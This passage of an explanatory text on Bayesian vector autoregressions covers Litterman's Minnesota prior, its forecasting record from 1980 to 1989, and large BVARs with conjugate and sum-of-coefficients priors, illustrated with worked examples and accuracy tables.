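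Dividing by $l$ shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more strongly toward zero. With λ = 0.2, the prior standard deviation is 0.2 on a series' own first lag, 0.1 on its second and 0.033 on its sixth. Litterman prefers this to choosing a lag length by a formula, because stopping a VAR at lag four assumes that nothing is known about the fourth coefficient and that the fifth is certainly zero.

The factor θ, between zero and one, shrinks the effects of other series' lags more than those of a series' own lags. With θ = 0, each series depends only on its own past. Litterman used 0.2 in his first tests and 0.3 in the model he later ran every month.

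The ratio $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ adjusts the prior for differences in the series' units. Litterman estimated each σ as the standard deviation of the errors from a six-lag autoregression of that series alone. Suppose mixer sales typically differ from such a forecast by 100 units and attachment sales by 10. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3, the prior standard deviation for the effect of last month's mixers on this month's attachments is 0.2 × 0.3 × 10/100 = 0.006. With a coefficient of that size, a typical surprise of 100 mixers changes the attachment forecast by 0.6 units, or 6 per cent of a typical attachment surprise. In the other direction the standard deviation is 0.6, so a surprise of 10 attachments changes the mixer forecast by 6 units, again 6 per cent of a typical surprise. Litterman scaled by surprises rather than by the overall variation of each series because he suspected that series respond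 to one another's unexpected movements.

A prior mean of one suits series in levels, such as prices or the unemployment rate, better than growth rates. Litterman used a mean of one for real output growth in his first model, though he later suggested that a lower mean might work better. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, call zero the common choice for growth rates. Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, use a mean of one only for series whose correlation with their own previous value exceeds 0.5, as it did for eight of their 15 US series. Their prior standard deviation for a series' own first lag is 0.22, close to Litterman's 0.2, but their θ is about 0.7, which allows much larger effects between series.

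### Estimation, one equation at a time

For a single coefficient, the prior and the least-squares estimate combine by the weighted average given earlier for shrinkage. Suppose the own first lag has an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, and its prior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The estimate gets a weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, and the result is

$$0.31 \times 0.6 + 0.69 \times 1 = 0.88 .$$

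A coefficient on another series, with an estimate of 0.4 and the same standard error, shrinks much further. If its prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the estimate gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and the coefficient becomes 0.04. The last column shows the results with about nine times as much data, which reduces the standard error to 0.1.

| Coefficient | Least squares | Prior mean | Prior sd | Result, standard error 0.3 | Result, standard error 0.1 |
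|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own first lag | 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Another series, θ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Another series, θ = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.11 |

With Litterman's θ of 0.3, the data must be very informative before another series has much influence. In the interview he said the other variables helped "at the margin".

An equation has many coefficients, and their estimates are correlated, so the actual calculation handles them together. If $X$ holds the lagged values and the constant, $y_i$ the series to forecast, $m_i$ the prior means and $V_i$ the prior variances on its diagonal, the estimate is

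$$\hat\phi_i = \left(X'X + \sigma_i^2 V_i^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(X'y_i + \sigma_i^2 V_i^{-1} m_i\right),$$

with a zero in $V_i^{-1}$ for the constant. This is ridge regression, except that it pulls the coefficients towards a random walk and pulls some harder than others.

The correlations can change the answer considerably. Suppose a series' own first two lags have estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.3, and λ = 0.2. Shrinking them separately gives 0.88 and 0.04, which add up to only 0.92. But in a persistent series the two estimates have a strong negative correlation, because the data fix their sum much better than either one. With a correlation of −0.95 the joint formula gives 0.96 and 0.03, which add up to 0.99. (Later models often include a sum-of-coefficients prior, which pulls this total towards one directly.)

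Litterman applied the formula to each equation separately. Without a prior, this would lose nothing, because every equation of a VAR has the same predictors and joint estimation would give the same coefficients. The prior breaks this equivalence by treating a series' own lags differently from the lags of other series, so the correlations between the equations' errors contain useful information. Litterman ignored these correlations because using them in his first model would have meant inverting a matrix with 301 rows and columns, a heavy computation in 1979. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) gives the same simplification, a fixed error covariance matrix with no correlations, as the reason the Minnesota prior remains practical for large systems.

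### Tests on data from the 1970s

The first model used six lags of seven quarterly US series, so each equation had 43 coefficients. When the test forecasts began in 1971, there were about two observations per coefficient. By the rough calculation used earlier for the appliances, estimation error alone would double the forecasts' squared error.

Litterman re-estimated the model every quarter until late 1975 and forecast up to eight quarters ahead. The table gives the RMSE relative to a no-change forecast, averaged over the eight horizons, with θ = 0.2.

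| Series | No prior | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output growth | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Private investment | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Commercial paper rate | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

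Without a prior, the VAR was less accurate than a no-change forecast for five of the seven series. Even the loosest prior provided most of the improvement, and the exact value of λ mattered little after that. Investment forecasts remained less accurate than the no-change forecast at every setting. The money supply result looks better than it is, because money grows steadily and a no-change forecast is easy to beat.

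Litterman judged λ = 0.2 the best overall on these same forecasts, so he tested that value on 1976 to 1979. He compared the model with two kinds of single-series model and with published forecasts from Chase Econometrics, a commercial firm. The figures are mean squared errors at two and eight quarters ahead. (At eight quarters, Chase's figures come from 14 forecasts and the others from 24.)

| Model | Real output growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate |
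|---|---|---|---|
| Single-series autoregression, no prior | 3.19 / 3.37 | 2.29 / 4.54 | 0.36 / 0.46 |
| Single-series ARIMA | 2.88 / 3.42 | 1.67 / 2.77 | 0.47 / 1.49 |
| Chase | 3.05 / 3.81 | 1.57 / 3.15 | 0.51 / 2.30 |
| Bayesian VAR | 2.84 / 3.28 | 1.43 / 1.51 | 0.38 / 0.96 |

The Bayesian VAR did best on output and, by a wide margin, on inflation, but the plain autoregression beat it on unemployment, with less than half the squared error at eight quarters. These comparisons do not isolate the value of using other series, because the Bayesian VAR, unlike the autoregression, also shrinks the coefficients on a series' own lags, and Litterman did not report a single-series model with the same shrinkage.

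Economists have disagreed about why the prior works. Litterman defends it as a realistic statement of how little anyone knows about the economy. Ramos replies that the prior does not come from economic theory and succeeds because it limits the damage when the model is wrong. If the true coefficients change over time, for example, least squares may estimate an own-lag coefficient above one, and the forecasts then explode. Pulling estimates towards one prevents this error, which is worse than estimating a coefficient below one. With a coefficient of 1.05, the effect of a shock grows to 2.7 times its original size after 20 quarters, whereas with 0.95 it shrinks to about a third.

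Another of Ramos's examples is less convincing. In it, a series depends only slightly on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.15, but its errors are strongly autocorrelated. Least squares with one lag gives a coefficient of 0.81. Ramos argues that the best coefficient for forecasting would be 0.95, which is closer to the prior's value of one than to 0.81. But 0.95 is best only in an equation that also includes second lags. In the one-lag equation, least squares with enough data minimises the squared error of one-step forecasts by construction. With Ramos's numbers, a random walk's squared error is 13 per cent higher.

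### Smoothing weights under the prior

Exponential smoothing with α = 1 is the random walk on which the Minnesota prior is centred, so smoothing and the prior mean give the same forecast for a series with no temporary noise. For noisier series, the table shows how far the smoothing weights on past values are from their prior means, measured in prior standard deviations with λ = 0.2.

| Own lag | Prior mean | Prior sd | Weight, α = 0.3 | Distance, α = 0.3 | Distance, α = 0.8 |
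|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.147 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.072 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

A series with α = 0.8 fits the prior well. With α = 0.3, the first weight is so far below one that the prior probability of a value that low is about 1 in 4,300, and the next three weights are each about two standard deviations from their prior means. The right way to forecast such a series is to average over many months, but the prior treats the weights that do this as very unlikely.

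How much this matters depends on the length of the history. Taken by itself, a first-lag estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.09 with ten years of monthly data, and the prior moves it only to 0.42. With two years of data, the standard error is about 0.2 and the prior moves the estimate to 0.66, so the forecast reacts too strongly to the latest month's noise. If the prior were tight enough to impose the random walk completely, the squared error of one-month forecasts for this series would be 49 per cent higher than with the correct smoothing weights. For a series with α = 0.8, it would be only 4 per cent higher.

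A monthly VAR with six lags cannot use observations more than six months old, which carry 12 per cent of the weight in exponential smoothing with α = 0.3. A moving-average term would capture all of them with one extra parameter, but Litterman left such terms out, as economists usually do.

The prior suits national output or interest rates better than monthly sales of waffle irons. A forecaster can adapt it to noisy series by raising λ or slowing the decay across lags, but either change weakens its protection against overfitting. Gruber and Kastner list the fixed decay and fixed tightness among the prior's weaknesses, since good default values are hard to justify in large models. In their simulations, Minnesota priors seemed to estimate the coefficients best when many small effects mattered, while more flexible priors did better when most effects were zero. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*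 (2023) cites evidence that the flexible priors do not seem to forecast better than the more sophisticated Minnesota priors.

### Five years of live forecasts

In May 1980 Litterman began publishing forecasts every month from a smaller model. It used six lags of six quarterly series: real gross national product (GNP), the GNP price deflator, business investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate, unemployment and the money supply. He set λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3. He sent out the forecasts for free and did not adjust them.

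Recipients often told him that the forecasts looked wild. The first forecast had unemployment rising from 6.1 per cent to above 11 per cent by the end of 1982, while the commercial firms Chase, Data Resources (DRI) and Wharton expected a peak between 7.5 and 8.2 per cent. Unemployment peaked at 10.8 per cent in late 1982.

One striking forecast is weak evidence, so Litterman compared all the forecasts made until May 1985. The RMSEs below are in percentage points for unemployment and are percentages of the actual level for the other variables. One-quarter-ahead forecasts are for the quarter in progress.

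| Variable | Quarters ahead | Bayesian VAR | Chase | DRI | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | 4 | 1.83 | 2.69 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| | 8 | 2.96 | 3.58 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| GNP deflator | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| | 4 | 2.97 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| | 8 | 8.03 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.31 |
| Nominal GNP | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| | 4 | 3.57 | 3.49 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
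| | 8 | 6.47 | 6.34 | 6.54 | 6.64 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| | 4 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| | 8 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.67 |

For real GNP, the VAR was the least accurate of the four in the current quarter but the most accurate at every longer horizon. Its lead was largest at six quarters, where its error was 42 per cent smaller than that of Wharton, the best of the commercial firms. It also led on unemployment from two to seven quarters ahead. The commercial firms charged thousands of dollars a year, while the VAR took about three minutes to run on a personal computer.

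The price forecasts were much worse than anyone else's, with errors about twice as large from four quarters on. Inflation had been the earlier model's greatest success in 1976 to 1979. The later model kept predicting accelerating inflation while inflation was falling, perhaps because it was fitted to data from the 1970s and, unlike the commercial forecasters, could not take account of the Fed's new determination to bring inflation down.

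The model forecast nominal GNP, which combines output and prices, about as well as the others did, despite its price errors. This was partly luck. Judging from the eight-quarter figures, its errors in output and prices tended to have opposite signs and partly cancelled, whereas Wharton's tended to have the same sign and added up.

Litterman also reports that the VAR was the closest of the four in 34.8 per cent of 1,604 comparisons, ahead of DRI with 27.3 per cent. This measure favours a forecaster whose forecasts differ from the others. If three firms publish nearly the same number, they split the wins when the outcome is closer to that number, while the fourth gets every win when the outcome is closer to its own.

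The live record's great strength is that nobody could use hindsight in designing the model, but the record is short. The 38 forecasts made eight quarters ahead cover only 13 target quarters, and the whole period contains two recessions and one fall in inflation. To measure the uncertainty, Litterman simulated 100 artificial histories from the model and used the variation in its RMSE across them as a standard error. The model's lead on real GNP at four to seven quarters was only 1.2 to 1.6 standard errors, and its lead on unemployment was at most 1.1. The clearest difference was on prices, where the model trailed the best competitor by 2.5 to 3.6 standard errors. These standard errors are a rough guide, since all the forecasters faced the same shocks and the differences between them may vary less than one forecaster's error.

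### The rest of the decade

After the five years, Litterman added the value of the dollar and a measure of stock prices to the model. In a retrospective test, these additions reduced the one-year-ahead error for the deflator by 32 per cent. He acknowledged that comparing the revised model with others' live forecasts would be unfair. Even a reduction that large would have left the live error at about 2.0 per cent, well above the commercial firms' 1.3 to 1.6 per cent.

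In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, extended the comparison to the end of 1989. His benchmark was the average RMSE of DRI, Wharton and two university forecasting groups, all of which adjusted their models by judgement. The table gives the Bayesian VAR's RMSE divided by that average, so figures above 1 mean the VAR was less accurate.

| Variable | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
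|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Real GNP | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Money supply | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Business investment | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| GNP deflator | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.13 |

The VAR kept its lead on unemployment at long horizons but lost most of its lead on real GNP. The other forecasters became much more accurate on real GNP after the recessions of the early 1980s, while the VAR got slightly worse at the longer horizons. The VAR's relative accuracy changed even more for business investment, where its forecasts were the best by a wide margin until early 1985 and the worst by a wide margin afterwards.

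The model behind these figures changed over time. Its builders added variables to improve the inflation forecasts, and Sims changed the statistical method in 1987. McNees rejects the idea that the forecasts were free of judgement because people kept revising the model, even though they never adjusted an individual forecast.

Judgement probably explains some of the VAR's disadvantage in the current quarter. McNees collected adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from four other forecasters, and the adjustments improved 62 per cent of the 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. The adjustments improved 90 per cent of the forecasts for short-term interest rates, which forecasters can observe during the quarter, and 55 per cent of those for real GNP. A quarterly VAR does not use data observed during the quarter unless its builder finds a way to include them.

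## 131 US monthly series: making a Bayesian vector autoregression large

Litterman's live model had six series. When he built one with 40 for policy analysis, he used a prior but also excluded variables from each equation in advance, leaving roughly ten. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, showed that such exclusions are unnecessary. They put 131 monthly US series into one VAR, excluded nothing, and tightened the prior to compensate.

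### Four systems

Their data run from January 1959 to December 2003 and cover output, employment, prices, wages, housing, money, interest rates and share prices. They took logarithms of most series but differenced none, to keep the information in the trends. Like Litterman's, their prior is centred on a random walk for series that wander, but for series that return to a mean it is centred on white noise (a first-lag coefficient of zero).

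They compared four systems, all with 13 lags:

| Series | What the system contains | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Employment, consumer prices, federal funds rate | 40 | 120 |
| 7 | Adds commodity prices, bank reserves and money | 92 | 644 |
| 20 | Adds income, consumption, unemployment, housing starts, share prices and others | 261 | 5,220 |
| 131 | The whole dataset, including sectoral detail | 1,704 | 223,224 |

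Each month they re-estimated the systems on the latest ten years of data and forecast employment, prices and the federal funds rate (the overnight interest rate the Fed targets) up to a year ahead. This gave 396 forecasts at each horizon, from 1971 to 2003, far more than in Litterman's live record.

With 120 months of data, least squares has no unique solution for the two larger systems. On the seven-series system, its squared errors were 5.6 to 7.6 times those of a random walk with drift at one month and 21 to 47 times at twelve months. The rough calculation used for the appliances gives a similar result for one-month forecasts. With 92 coefficients and the 107 months left after using the first 13 only as lags, squared error increases 7.6 times.

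### The conjugate prior

Litterman treated the error covariance matrix Σ as known and diagonal. Bańbura and colleagues gave it a prior too, the normal–inverse-Wishart:

$$\Sigma \sim IW(S_0, \nu_0), \qquad \text{vec}(B)\mid\Sigma \sim N\big(\text{vec}(B_0),\ \Sigma\otimes\Omega_0\big).$$

The inverse-Wishart is a distribution over covariance matrices. $B$ holds the coefficients, one column per equation, and $B_0$ holds their prior means. With the product $\Sigma\otimes\Omega_0$, the coefficients of equation $i$ have prior covariance matrix $\Sigma_{ii}\Omega_0$, where $\Sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of that equation's errors. The prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior has the same form, so the posterior mean and variance can be computed from a formula without simulation.

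The drawback is that $\Omega_0$ is the same for every equation. Its entry for lag $l$ of series $j$ is $\lambda^2/(l^2\sigma_j^2)$, and multiplying by the error variance $\sigma_i^2$ gives the Minnesota variance with θ = 1. To get θ below one, the entry for last month's kettle sales would have to be smaller in the toaster equation than in the kettle equation, but both equations share the same entry. So this prior cannot shrink other series' lags more than a series' own. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) notes a further restriction, that every equation must have the same predictors, which rules out exclusions like Litterman's.

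Losing θ seems to reduce accuracy little on average. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2011), in *Bayesian VARs*, forecast 18 monthly US series with the conjugate prior and with Litterman's prior, in which they set θ to 0.5 or 0.2. The two priors were about equally accurate, except that Litterman's was considerably better for the federal funds rate. In smaller systems for Canada, France and the UK, the conjugate prior was often more accurate in over 60 per cent of the comparisons, but Litterman's again did well on policy interest rates. Perhaps a policy rate, which moves in steps and then stays put, is so close to a random walk that the lags of 17 other series add mostly noise.

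*Asymmetric Conjugate Priors for Large Bayesian VARs* (Chan, 2021) restores θ and keeps the formulas. It rewrites the system so that each equation also contains the current values of the series listed before it. The remaining errors are uncorrelated, so the equations can be estimated separately, each with its own prior variances.

### Artificial observations

Bańbura and colleagues impose the prior by adding invented months to the data. Suppose mixer sales have a typical surprise of 100 units, attachment sales one of 10, and λ = 0.2. One invented month has mixer sales of 500 both in that month and in the month before, and zero for everything else, including the constant. In the mixer equation this reads

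$$500 = \phi \times 500 + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{sd}(\varepsilon) = 100,$$

which makes φ equal to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the attachment equation the same month reads $0 = \phi \times 500 + \varepsilon$ with an error of about 10, so φ is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02. These are the Minnesota values with θ = 1. Similar months, with larger numbers on the right-hand side, cover the longer lags.

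The largest system needs 1,703 invented months for its lag coefficients, 131 for the covariance matrix and one for the constants. That makes 1,835, about 15 for every real month. If $Y_*$ and $X_*$ hold the real and invented data together, the posterior mean is ordinary least squares on both:

$$\tilde B = (X_*'X_*)^{-1}X_*'Y_* .$$

The invented months make the matrix invertible, no matter how few real months there are. All 131 equations use the same inverse, which has 1,704 rows and columns.

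The posterior mean is the same as under Litterman's prior with θ = 1, so the more elaborate treatment of Σ does not improve the point forecasts. It helps model the joint distribution of the errors, which a forecaster needs for totals and an economist needs to work out the effects of a change in interest rates.

### Why λ has to fall

Each added series puts 13 more coefficients in each equation, and each coefficient can move the forecast away from the random walk. Suppose every lagged value is one typical surprise away from zero. With seven series and λ = 0.262, the value Bańbura and colleagues used, the prior standard deviation of the forecast around the random walk is 0.9 typical surprises. With 131 series and the same λ, it would be 3.8, which is implausibly large for monthly employment.

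They set λ by in-sample fit. They fitted the three-series system to the 1960s by least squares and recorded its average squared one-month error relative to the random walk's. For each larger system they then chose the λ that gave the same fit for the same three variables, and kept it for the whole test. This gave λ = 0.262 for seven series, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131. The rule allows a fair comparison of systems of different sizes, but the target is somewhat arbitrary because it is the fit of a small VAR that itself overfits. They report similar results for a range of other targets.

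A λ of 0.035 might seem to wipe out everything the other series could contribute. It doesn't if the series move together, a result that Bańbura and colleagues take from earlier work by De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin. The variation in a set of predictors splits into uncorrelated movements, called principal components. If the innovations have variance one and the data cover $T$ months, shrinkage keeps the following share of the least-squares effect of a movement with variance $d$:

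$$\frac{Td}{Td + 1/\lambda^2}.$$

Suppose the series have variance one, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and only the first lag matters. With $T$ = 120, the shares are:

| Series | λ | Share kept of the common movement | Share kept of any other movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.262 | 97% | 80% |
| 7 | 0.035 | 37% | 7% |
| 131 | 0.262 | 100% | 80% |
| 131 | 0.035 | 91% | 7% |

With 131 series, the common movement has a variance of 66, so the data outweigh even a very tight prior. The other 130 movements have a variance of only 0.5 each, so the prior shrinks their effects almost to zero. This is desirable if they are mostly noise, but it also shrinks any effect specific to one series. If mixers alone led attachments, with a true coefficient of 0.2, the estimate would average about 0.015. A large Bayesian VAR is therefore a poor tool for finding which product leads which.

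### Accuracy by size

The table gives squared errors relative to a random walk with drift. The two columns for three series show results from models fitted by least squares without a prior. In the second, the number of lags was selected using the BIC, an information criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily than the AIC.

| Variable | Months ahead | 3 series, 13 lags | 3 series, lags by BIC | 7 series | 20 series | 131 series |
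|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| | 3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| | 6 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| | 12 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | 3 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | 6 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | 12 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
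| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.86 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| | 3 | 1.77 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | 6 | 2.08 | 1.51 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| | 12 | 2.59 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 |

Comparing the largest system with the first column exaggerates the value of more data. At one month, using fewer lags in the three-series VAR accounts for 60 per cent of the improvement for employment and 87 per cent for prices. Compared with the second column, which is the fairer baseline, the 131-series system reduces the squared error for employment by 37 per cent at one month and by half at three months.

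The price results are also less impressive than they look, because the benchmark was easy to improve on in the 1970s and 1980s. The benchmark is a random walk with drift for the price level, which predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past ten years.

Bańbura and colleagues conclude that 20 series are enough for forecasting. That is true for prices, where the seven-series system was already nearly as good up to six months ahead, and for the interest rate, where the largest system was much worse at twelve months. The conclusion seems too strong for employment, where going from 20 to 131 series lowered the squared error by another 15 per cent at one month and about 25 per cent at three and six months. This may be because the extra series include detailed labour-market data.

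In other tests, too, the useful size was around 20 variables. Carriero and colleagues cite work by Gary Koop in which accuracy rose with size only up to about that number. In their own test, 18 series generally gave better forecasts than seven, except for the federal funds rate at short horizons. *Large SVARs* (2025) takes the 2010 result and Koop's to show only that a forecaster can enlarge a VAR without losing accuracy. This matters to central banks that want one consistent forecast of everything they follow.

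### The sum-of-coefficients prior

The interest-rate forecasts get worse with the horizon, and in the largest system they end with nearly twice the random walk's squared error. The Minnesota prior treats each coefficient separately, so small mistakes can add up across 13 lags and many series. Writing the VAR in changes shows where they add up:

$$\Delta y_t = c - (I - A_1 - \dots - A_p)\,y_{t-1} + \text{lagged changes} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

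where $A_l$ holds the coefficients on lag $l$. If the matrix in brackets is zero, only past changes affect the forecast. If it is not, the levels of the series keep pushing the forecast in some direction. Suppose the coefficients on attachments' own lags add up to one, and those on mixers add up to 0.02 when they should add up to zero. If mixer sales rise permanently by 1,000 units, the attachment forecast then rises by an extra 20 units a month for as long as the forecast runs.

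The sum-of-coefficients prior pulls the matrix in brackets towards zero. It adds one more invented month per series, in which that series has the same value as in all 13 lags and everything else is zero. The model fits these months perfectly if each series' coefficients on its own lags add up to one and its coefficients on the lags of each other series add up to zero. Vector exponential smoothing with only a level satisfies both conditions exactly. The parameter τ controls the prior's strength, and as τ approaches zero the model becomes a VAR in differences, with no long-run relations between levels. Bańbura and colleagues set τ = 10λ, which they consider loose.

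The prior's actual tightness depends on the average level of the series, because the invented value is that average divided by τ. For a series in logarithms, the average depends on the unit of measurement. The logarithm of 90 million employees is 11.4 if they are counted in thousands and 4.5 if they are counted in millions. Counting in thousands therefore makes the prior two and a half times as tight.

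The prior made a large difference at long horizons. Each cell gives the relative squared error without it and with it.

| Variable | Months ahead | 7 series | 20 series | 131 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 12 | 1.21 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.50 |
| Consumer prices | 12 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate | 3 | 1.07 / 1.28 | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.82 |
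| | 6 | 1.30 / 1.40 | 1.30 / 0.96 | 1.29 / 0.92 |
| | 12 | 1.71 / 1.61 | 1.48 / 0.93 | 1.93 / 0.92 |

With 20 or 131 series, the interest-rate forecasts now beat the random walk at every horizon, though a ratio of 0.92 means that the typical error is only 4 per cent smaller. One-month forecasts hardly changed. Without this prior, the largest system's estimates of how the economy responds to a rise in interest rates also became very uncertain after two years and eventually explosive.

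Differencing the data first is a cruder alternative. Carriero and colleagues found that models in growth rates were more accurate than models in levels in 74 per cent of cases, and that errors were about 11 per cent larger on average in levels. Their levels model had no sum-of-coefficients prior, so this does not show that differencing is more accurate than a levels model with that prior.

### Comparison with factor models

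Before 2010, forecasters with a hundred or more series mostly used factor models, which compress the series into a few principal components and forecast from those. Bańbura and colleagues compared their Bayesian VAR with one such model, which adds one or three principal components of the 131 series to the small VAR. The factor model forecast poorly with 13 lags and no prior. With lags chosen by BIC, the version with three components was about as accurate as the 20-series Bayesian VAR on employment and slightly worse on prices.

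The 131-series VAR forecast both employment and prices more accurately than that version at every horizon. At one year, its squared errors were 0.78 against 0.84 for employment and 0.44 against 0.54 for prices. The factor model forecast the interest rate better at one year, with a squared error of 1.46 against the VAR's 1.93, but adding the sum-of-coefficients prior reversed the order.

The fairly small gaps make sense because strong shrinkage keeps mainly the large common movements, as a factor model does by construction. De Mol and colleagues had found the two approaches about equally accurate on differenced data. The VAR's advantage may therefore come partly from using levels, since the factors came from differenced series.

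### Choosing λ since 2010

Matching the fit of a small VAR does not aim at forecast accuracy. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, treat the choice of λ as an estimation problem. Their criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model and its prior give to the data before seeing them. It is a sum of one-step forecast scores:

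$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid\lambda) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\lambda).$$

A λ that is too small makes the forecasts miss patterns in the data, while one that is too large spreads the prior over extreme coefficients, so the model assigns little probability to the observed data. With the conjugate prior, this probability, called the marginal likelihood, has a closed form, so we can try many values of λ quickly. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* reports that Giannone and colleagues forecast substantially better by using it to choose λ than with commonly used fixed values.

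Carriero, Clark and Marcellino gained much less from the same criterion. Their default setting of 0.1 multiplies the prior variance, which corresponds to λ = 0.32, and the marginal likelihood was highest at 0.50 to 0.55. Switching to the higher value reduced errors by about 5 per cent for some variables but raised them for others, and the average barely changed. Those forecasts used one lag, which leaves little to shrink. The number of lags mattered more. Increasing it from one to twelve reduced errors by about 4 per cent on average and by up to 25 per cent for weekly hours, though the interest-rate forecasts got up to 13 per cent worse. It was hard to improve on twelve lags with the default tightness.

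These findings are compatible if the default happened to suit the data. But λ = 0.32 for 18 series, mostly in growth rates, is about three times the 0.108 that Bańbura and colleagues used for 20 series in levels, so a forecaster with new data cannot simply copy a value. Estimating λ takes little effort and reduces the risk of using an unsuitable value.

The data often support a wide range of values for λ and θ. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) searches over both together in three systems. As λ rises, the best θ falls, so that their product, the prior standard deviation on other series' first lags, stays between 0.1 and 0.2. With θ at its best value for each λ, any λ between 0.15 and 0.3 has a marginal likelihood within a factor of ten of the best in two of the systems. The data evidently determine how hard to shrink the coefficients on other series' lags more precisely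 than how hard to shrink those on a series' own lags.

Another criterion, the log predictive score, leaves out the early terms of the sum, where the prior has the most influence. *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs* (2025) describes it as much more robust to the prior than the marginal likelihood. In practice, however, it can be very unreliable, as Gustafsson and Villani (2026) found in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, using a VAR for US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. Their prior is not conjugate, so they had to simulate the scores. They scored 200 quarters in the usual way, one quarter at a time, and repeated the whole calculation five times with different random numbers. The best λ came out as 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45.

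Much of the noise came from the third quarter of 1980, when the federal funds rate was unexpectedly low. The model gave that outcome a tiny probability, and the estimate of a tiny probability depends on the few simulated parameter values that come closest to predicting the outcome. Gustafsson and Villani instead subtract the log marginal likelihood of the first 43 quarters from that of the whole sample, which in theory gives the same score. This needs two simulations instead of 200, and the selected value was 0.55 four times and 0.50 once. The conjugate prior avoids the problem because each one-step score has an exact formula.

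### What it costs to add series

Computing time depends mainly on whether the prior is conjugate. The growth rates below, for $n$ series and $p$ lags, come from *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*.

| Method | Cost grows with | Cost of 131 series relative to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate prior | $n^3p^3$ | 280 |
| Other priors, one equation at a time | $n^4p^3$ | 1,800 |
| Other priors, all equations together | $n^6p^3$ | 79,000 |

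For the largest system, the last method would need a covariance matrix with 223,224 rows and columns, which takes about 400 gigabytes to store, compared with 23 megabytes for the conjugate prior's matrix.

Chan timed 10,000 draws from the posterior for systems with four lags on a desktop computer. With his prior, the draws took 1.3 seconds for 25 series and 28 seconds for 100. An equation-by-equation method for other priors took 58 seconds and 43 minutes respectively, and a later correction makes that method three to ten times slower. Chopin and colleagues point out that once a model also lets volatility change over time, simulation limits its size. Their faster sampler has the same order of computational complexity, and they demonstrate it on 15 series.

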